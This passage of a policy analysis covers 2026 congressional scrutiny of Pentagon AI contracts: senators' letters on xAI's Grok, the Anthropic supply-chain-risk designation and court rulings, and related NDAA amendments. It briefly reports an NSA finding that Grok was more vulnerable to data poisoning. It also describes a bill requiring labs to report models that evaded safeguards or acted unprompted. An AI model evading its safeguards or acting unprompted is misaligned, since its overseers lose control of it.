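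Other Democrats wrote after Hegseth announced at SpaceX in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's model on the Pentagon's network. Six senators, including Chris Van Hollen, Richard Durbin and Jon Ossoff, signed a letter dated 9 February (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). They asked whether the Pentagon had compared Grok with other systems before the announcement, and how it would protect service members' data. They also asked whether X, Musk's social network, or any third party would get the Pentagon's prompts, outputs or logs. They asked the same about SpaceX, already a defense contractor, because it had just bought xAI. They wanted answers by 2 March.

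Warren's third letter, dated 15 March 2026, followed reports that the Pentagon had agreed to allow Grok in classified systems. Warren (2026) relied heavily on a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had reviewed Grok and found security concerns that other models did not have. People who had reviewed Grok in the government setting told the Journal that it was more vulnerable than its rivals to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a system's output by feeding it false or manipulated data. The Journal also reported that the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety and resigned partly over the neglect of such concerns.

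The letter also cited the exposure of hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations in Google search results, and an estimate that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children.

Warren set a 30 March deadline for ten questions and requests. She asked for a copy of the agreement and for the Pentagon's communications with Musk and xAI about it. She wanted summaries of the concerns raised by the NSA and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, and of what the Pentagon had done about each. She also asked about safeguards against leaks and cyberattacks, the testing of Grok, and whether it would be used in operational systems where an error could affect targeting.

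The Pentagon has not publicly given a substantive answer to any of these letters, though it may have replied in private. In July, Warren was still complaining of the Pentagon's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers" about its AI contracts.

### Which complaints are about xAI

Several of the objections would apply to any lab. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could also gain from training on military data, and the Pentagon could come to depend on any of them. Officials should be able to show how they tested each model and who is responsible when it fails. Warren and Schmitt's bill would address some of these objections without naming a company. A competitive award with a public record would also have done much to show whether xAI received special treatment.

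Musk's government job, the timing of xAI's entry and the reported NSA findings are specific to xAI. The NSA findings are the strongest evidence against putting Grok on classified networks because they compare it with other models, but the review is classified, so outsiders have only the Journal's account. Grok's antisemitic posts came from the public version on X, and a government version might not have the same instructions or filters. The posts are better evidence of careless releases at xAI than of how Grok would handle a supply report. Warren also quoted a Vox article, more than a year old by March 2026, on Grok's advice about murder and terrorism.

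Neither the Pentagon nor xAI has publicly answered these criticisms point by point. The best case for the award is that the Pentagon gave four labs the same spending ceiling, which it might never reach, and that a fourth supplier gives it more choice. xAI has marketed Grok as "unfiltered" and "truth-seeking", which could appeal to a military buyer that wants a chatbot that refuses fewer requests. These points support having several suppliers, but they do not explain why xAI was a good fourth choice or how the Pentagon dealt with the NSA's concerns.

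No Republican appears to have sent a public letter objecting to the xAI award, although Schmitt and Fallon backed competition rules that would have covered it. In July 2026 Warren widened her questions again, asking for the full terms of all eight classified-network agreements from May, including how they differed from xAI's February deal, with answers due by 20 July (Warren, 2026). MeriTalk reported that she also wrote to the chief executives of seven of the suppliers.

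### Whether more suppliers solve the problem

Buying from several labs is now both Pentagon and presidential policy. NSPM-11, a memorandum of June 2026, orders onboarding from multiple vendors. Having several vendors helps most in an office portal, where a user who dislikes one chatbot can open another, but it also strengthens the Pentagon's negotiating position. Warren's July letter cited a report that officials hoped the eight deals would push Anthropic to accept their terms. She objected to the tactic, though such leverage is much of the reason a buyer wants competition.

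The Pentagon may have less choice than the number of suppliers suggests. Reflection, one of the eight companies, had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote, so it could not have taken over another lab's work at short notice. Microsoft and OpenAI, also on the list, are business partners, and Warren and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had asked Microsoft in 2025 whether that partnership might break antitrust law. Buying from xAI gives the Pentagon another source of models but makes it more dependent on SpaceX, a contractor it already relies on.

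Onboarding can also be slow. Grok reached GenAI.mil at the end of August 2026, more than seven months after Hegseth's announcement, while the House bill's target is 30 days. A faster process would make it easier to replace a supplier, but it would leave less time for the kind of review that reportedly found problems with Grok. Section 1512 calls for supply-chain risk assessments and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, but it does not specify what should happen if these take longer than a month.

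Warren asked in July how the Pentagon chooses a model for each use and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models. Without such tests, the Pentagon would not know which suppliers could replace another.

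## The Anthropic dispute and the 2027 defense bills

The Pentagon was already replacing Anthropic, one of its main suppliers, when Warren asked in July 2026 how the department compares models. Anthropic let the military use its model, Claude, for most purposes, including classified work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not change its terms.

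At the end of February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to remove Anthropic's products within six months, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, a summary of a Nextgov story. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers defense systems, which can bar it from Pentagon work. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

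### The designation in court

The Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns the risk that "an adversary" could sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before using it to exclude a supplier, officials must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 of title 41 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which fits an American company more easily. It normally requires officials to give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but in an urgent case an agency head can act first and complete those steps later.

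Anthropic challenged both actions. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the title 10 designation, finding that Anthropic was likely to prove illegal retaliation. The title 41 case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as that law requires, and Anthropic lost there in September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the designation, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was weighing its options. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

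The administration was divided. Three weeks before the ruling, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026). Congress can still act after the ruling because it can amend the statutes behind both designations.

### Who should decide what a model may do

The case for the Pentagon is that voters and courts can hold officials, but not a software company, accountable for how the military uses force. Other military suppliers, such as companies that make artillery shells, do not approve targets. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the supplier will not object partway through.

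One argument for Anthropic is that a lab may know better than its customer where its model fails. Another is that the word "lawful" excludes little. No US statute bans autonomous weapons outright. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite its own directives. Agencies can also buy some data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and a capable model could combine it into detailed profiles of millions of people.

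Neither argument settles whether the designation was justified. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from another lab, as any customer can when it dislikes a seller's terms. A designation goes further because it can also keep the supplier's products out of other contractors' Pentagon work. Someone could believe that a supplier should not limit lawful military use and still think the designation was excessive.

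### Two attempts to protect suppliers

Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, tried to ban this kind of penalty with an amendment to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry toward defense needs. The amendment would have prohibited federal agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology products, though it apparently would not have required agencies to keep buying from those companies. It failed in committee on a party-line vote, 16 to 25.

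Supporters argued that Anthropic had sought "reasonable guardrails" and that the Pentagon had threatened to blacklist it for doing so. Republican opponents replied that the Defense Production Act was the wrong place for the issue and that the proposal was premature. "We haven't even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence as a body," one member said, as quoted by Briefly. These objections concern the timing and the choice of bill, so the party split doesn't necessarily mean that Republicans supported the designation.

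The idea may get another chance. In July the House added a reauthorization of the Defense Production Act to H.R. 8800, its fiscal 2027 NDAA, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments and their outcomes. French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the reauthorization. Negotiators on the final defense bill will therefore consider the act, but the idea starts from a weak position because it lost by nine votes in committee.

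George Whitesides, another California Democrat, proposed an amendment that would require the Pentagon to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting against it. This would matter most where current law lets officials act first. The Pentagon could still designate a company over its terms of use, but officials would have to state their reasons while the company could still answer them. That might attract members who do not want to take Anthropic's side. No amendment by Whitesides appears on the Cloakroom's floor list, so the protection would have to be in the text the committee sent to the floor or come from the Senate.

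### Reporting by AI contractors

Banks and Gillibrand's Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would require AI contractors with deals of $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon more about their security and their models. The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations. The bill does not address the dispute over permitted uses.

According to Vincent, companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to model weights and training, and any suspected theft or sabotage. They would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. Besides the 72-hour deadline for national security incidents, companies would have to report a vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that it is material. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information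 is still accurate and complete.

Under the seven-day rule, the company is the first to judge what is material, so a lab that is slow to decide that something is material gets more time. The 90-day certification partly makes up for this weakness, since an executive would regularly have to vouch for the whole record.

The sponsors had different worries. Banks told DefenseScoop that adversaries were working to steal American technology and that the bill would help "stop insider threats". Gillibrand, who had earlier introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656), said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Both could support the bill because it covers spies at labs as well as models that misbehave.

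The House has adopted only a mild version of this idea. An amendment from Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, would direct the Pentagon to issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats, espionage and other personnel risks, with no penalty for companies that ignore it. The House was stricter about Chinese technology. It adopted a proposal from Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, to require contractors that the Pentagon considers operationally critical to report within 72 hours any Chinese-linked hardware, software or firmware on covered networks. The deadline would not apply to a model that evades its safeguards.

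Another amendment, proposed by Alabama Republican Barry Moore, would make the AI deals easier to trace by ending the exemption that keeps spending under other transaction agreements off USASpending.gov. It would show how much the Pentagon had spent, but not the contract terms. Section 817 of the Senate committee's bill, S. 4784, deals with the same subject, which makes it more likely that the final law will include something on it.

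### Autonomous weapons

The House bill deals with autonomous weapons mainly through reports. Section 1524 calls for a report every six months on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, added a requirement to publish an unclassified summary of each report "to the maximum extent practicable". That wording lets officials leave things out, but a public summary twice a year would still make it harder for the Pentagon to loosen its rules on human control without anyone noticing. Those rules matter more once suppliers have agreed to let the Pentagon use their products for any lawful purpose.

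Other parts of the bill are meant to get such weapons built faster. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, won an amendment directing the Pentagon to develop and test a range of low-cost weapons and move them into production. These include cruise missiles, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and autonomous systems. The Pentagon would have to use commercial buying methods. The Cloakroom's summary describes the amendment as similar to section 212 of the Senate bill, with added provisions on autonomous systems. Both chambers therefore agree on buying cheap weapons in quantity, but the House amendment goes further on how to buy and maintain the autonomous ones.

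Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, asked for a report on low-cost autonomy modules that fit many kinds of small drone. In his summary, he called the bill's existing language on AI autopilots "a start" and extended it to targeting. He was thus asking the Pentagon to look at faster buying in an area where Anthropic had set one of its limits.

None of the amendments on the floor list would write Anthropic's two limits into law. The closest on surveillance, from Arizona Republican Eli Crane, would create a pilot program to look for phone apps that expose service members to commercial tracking. It would protect troops from data collection but would not limit what the military does with data about civilians.

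The House adopted all these amendments by voice vote, in five packages totaling nearly 300 amendments. Leaders of both parties usually clear such packages in advance, so adoption shows that nobody with influence objected strongly, but not how many members supported or had read a particular amendment.

### Harrigan and a government-led AI project

Pat Harrigan, who also secured the House's repair amendment, wanted the Pentagon to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), filed in June, would set up an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the CDAO. The amendment defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts "across a wide variety of domains", including cyber offense, research and self-improvement.

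One clause would have the office assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI or other highly advanced AI. The office would examine the project's size, location, chain of command, staff, security and geopolitical consequences. The clause would not start or fund such a project, but it would make the Pentagon study whether to build its own frontier models, after the Anthropic dispute had shown one drawback of buying them.

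The text would also affect the companies. The CDAO would:

- review the labs' own plans for managing dangerous capabilities
- define tiers of AGI, which would inform what the Pentagon asks for when it buys
- plan with AI developers and computing providers for a national security crisis
- draw up ways to keep the most dangerous systems from spreading, possibly borrowing from the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets.

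The last item could matter more to a lab than the proposed study, because rules modeled on those for nuclear secrets could restrict who works on a model and what the company may publish, even if the government never built a model. The staffing provisions are friendlier to industry. The Pentagon would send its AGI staff to work at leading labs for at least 90 days at a time, which would build expertise but also bring officials close to the companies they buy from.

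In July, the House adopted a Harrigan amendment on the CDAO, No. 153, by voice vote. The Cloakroom's one-sentence summary mentions tracking China's AI capabilities and a preparedness strategy against adversaries' AI, but not a government-led project. This omission is weak evidence that the clause had been removed, since the summary also leaves out most of the other duties in the text, which was 17 pages long when Harrigan filed it. It is therefore uncertain whether the House has asked for the study, which would also need the Senate's agreement.

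### Where the bills stand

As of 5 December 2026 the fiscal 2027 NDAA appears to be unfinished, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 4 June after charged debates about the Iran war and other matters, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version on 14 July, when a motion to proceed won 50 to 46 but fell short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed H.R. 8800 on 22 July by 216 to 212.

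*House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats in both chambers objected to the war. Adam Smith, who had co-sponsored the SPEED Act with Rogers a year earlier, argued that supporting "anything in the defense area" now meant supporting the war. The narrow House vote is therefore a poor guide to what members think of the AI provisions.

House Republicans added another obstacle when they used the rule for floor debate to attach the SAVE America Act to the defense bill before it went to the Senate. The act would impose stricter identification requirements on voters. Senate Republican leaders have said they lack the votes to pass it, and Trump has said he will sign no other legislation until it reaches him. Senators could remove the act, as some House Republicans feared, but Trump might then refuse to sign a defense bill that both parties had accepted.

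The full Senate had not passed its bill by mid-October. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text, although it shows little sign of updates since July. Congress has little time left to pass a compromise, but it still has some, since it passed the previous year's in December.

Defense funding for 2027 is also unsettled. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $1.07 trillion. It criticizes the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology, but its opening list of priorities for extra money covers munitions, drones, missile defense, shipbuilding and the like, and doesn't mention AI suppliers. On 23 November, nearly two months into the fiscal year, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee,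 said Congress still had to settle the year's appropriations. He expected a total closer to $1 trillion, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*.
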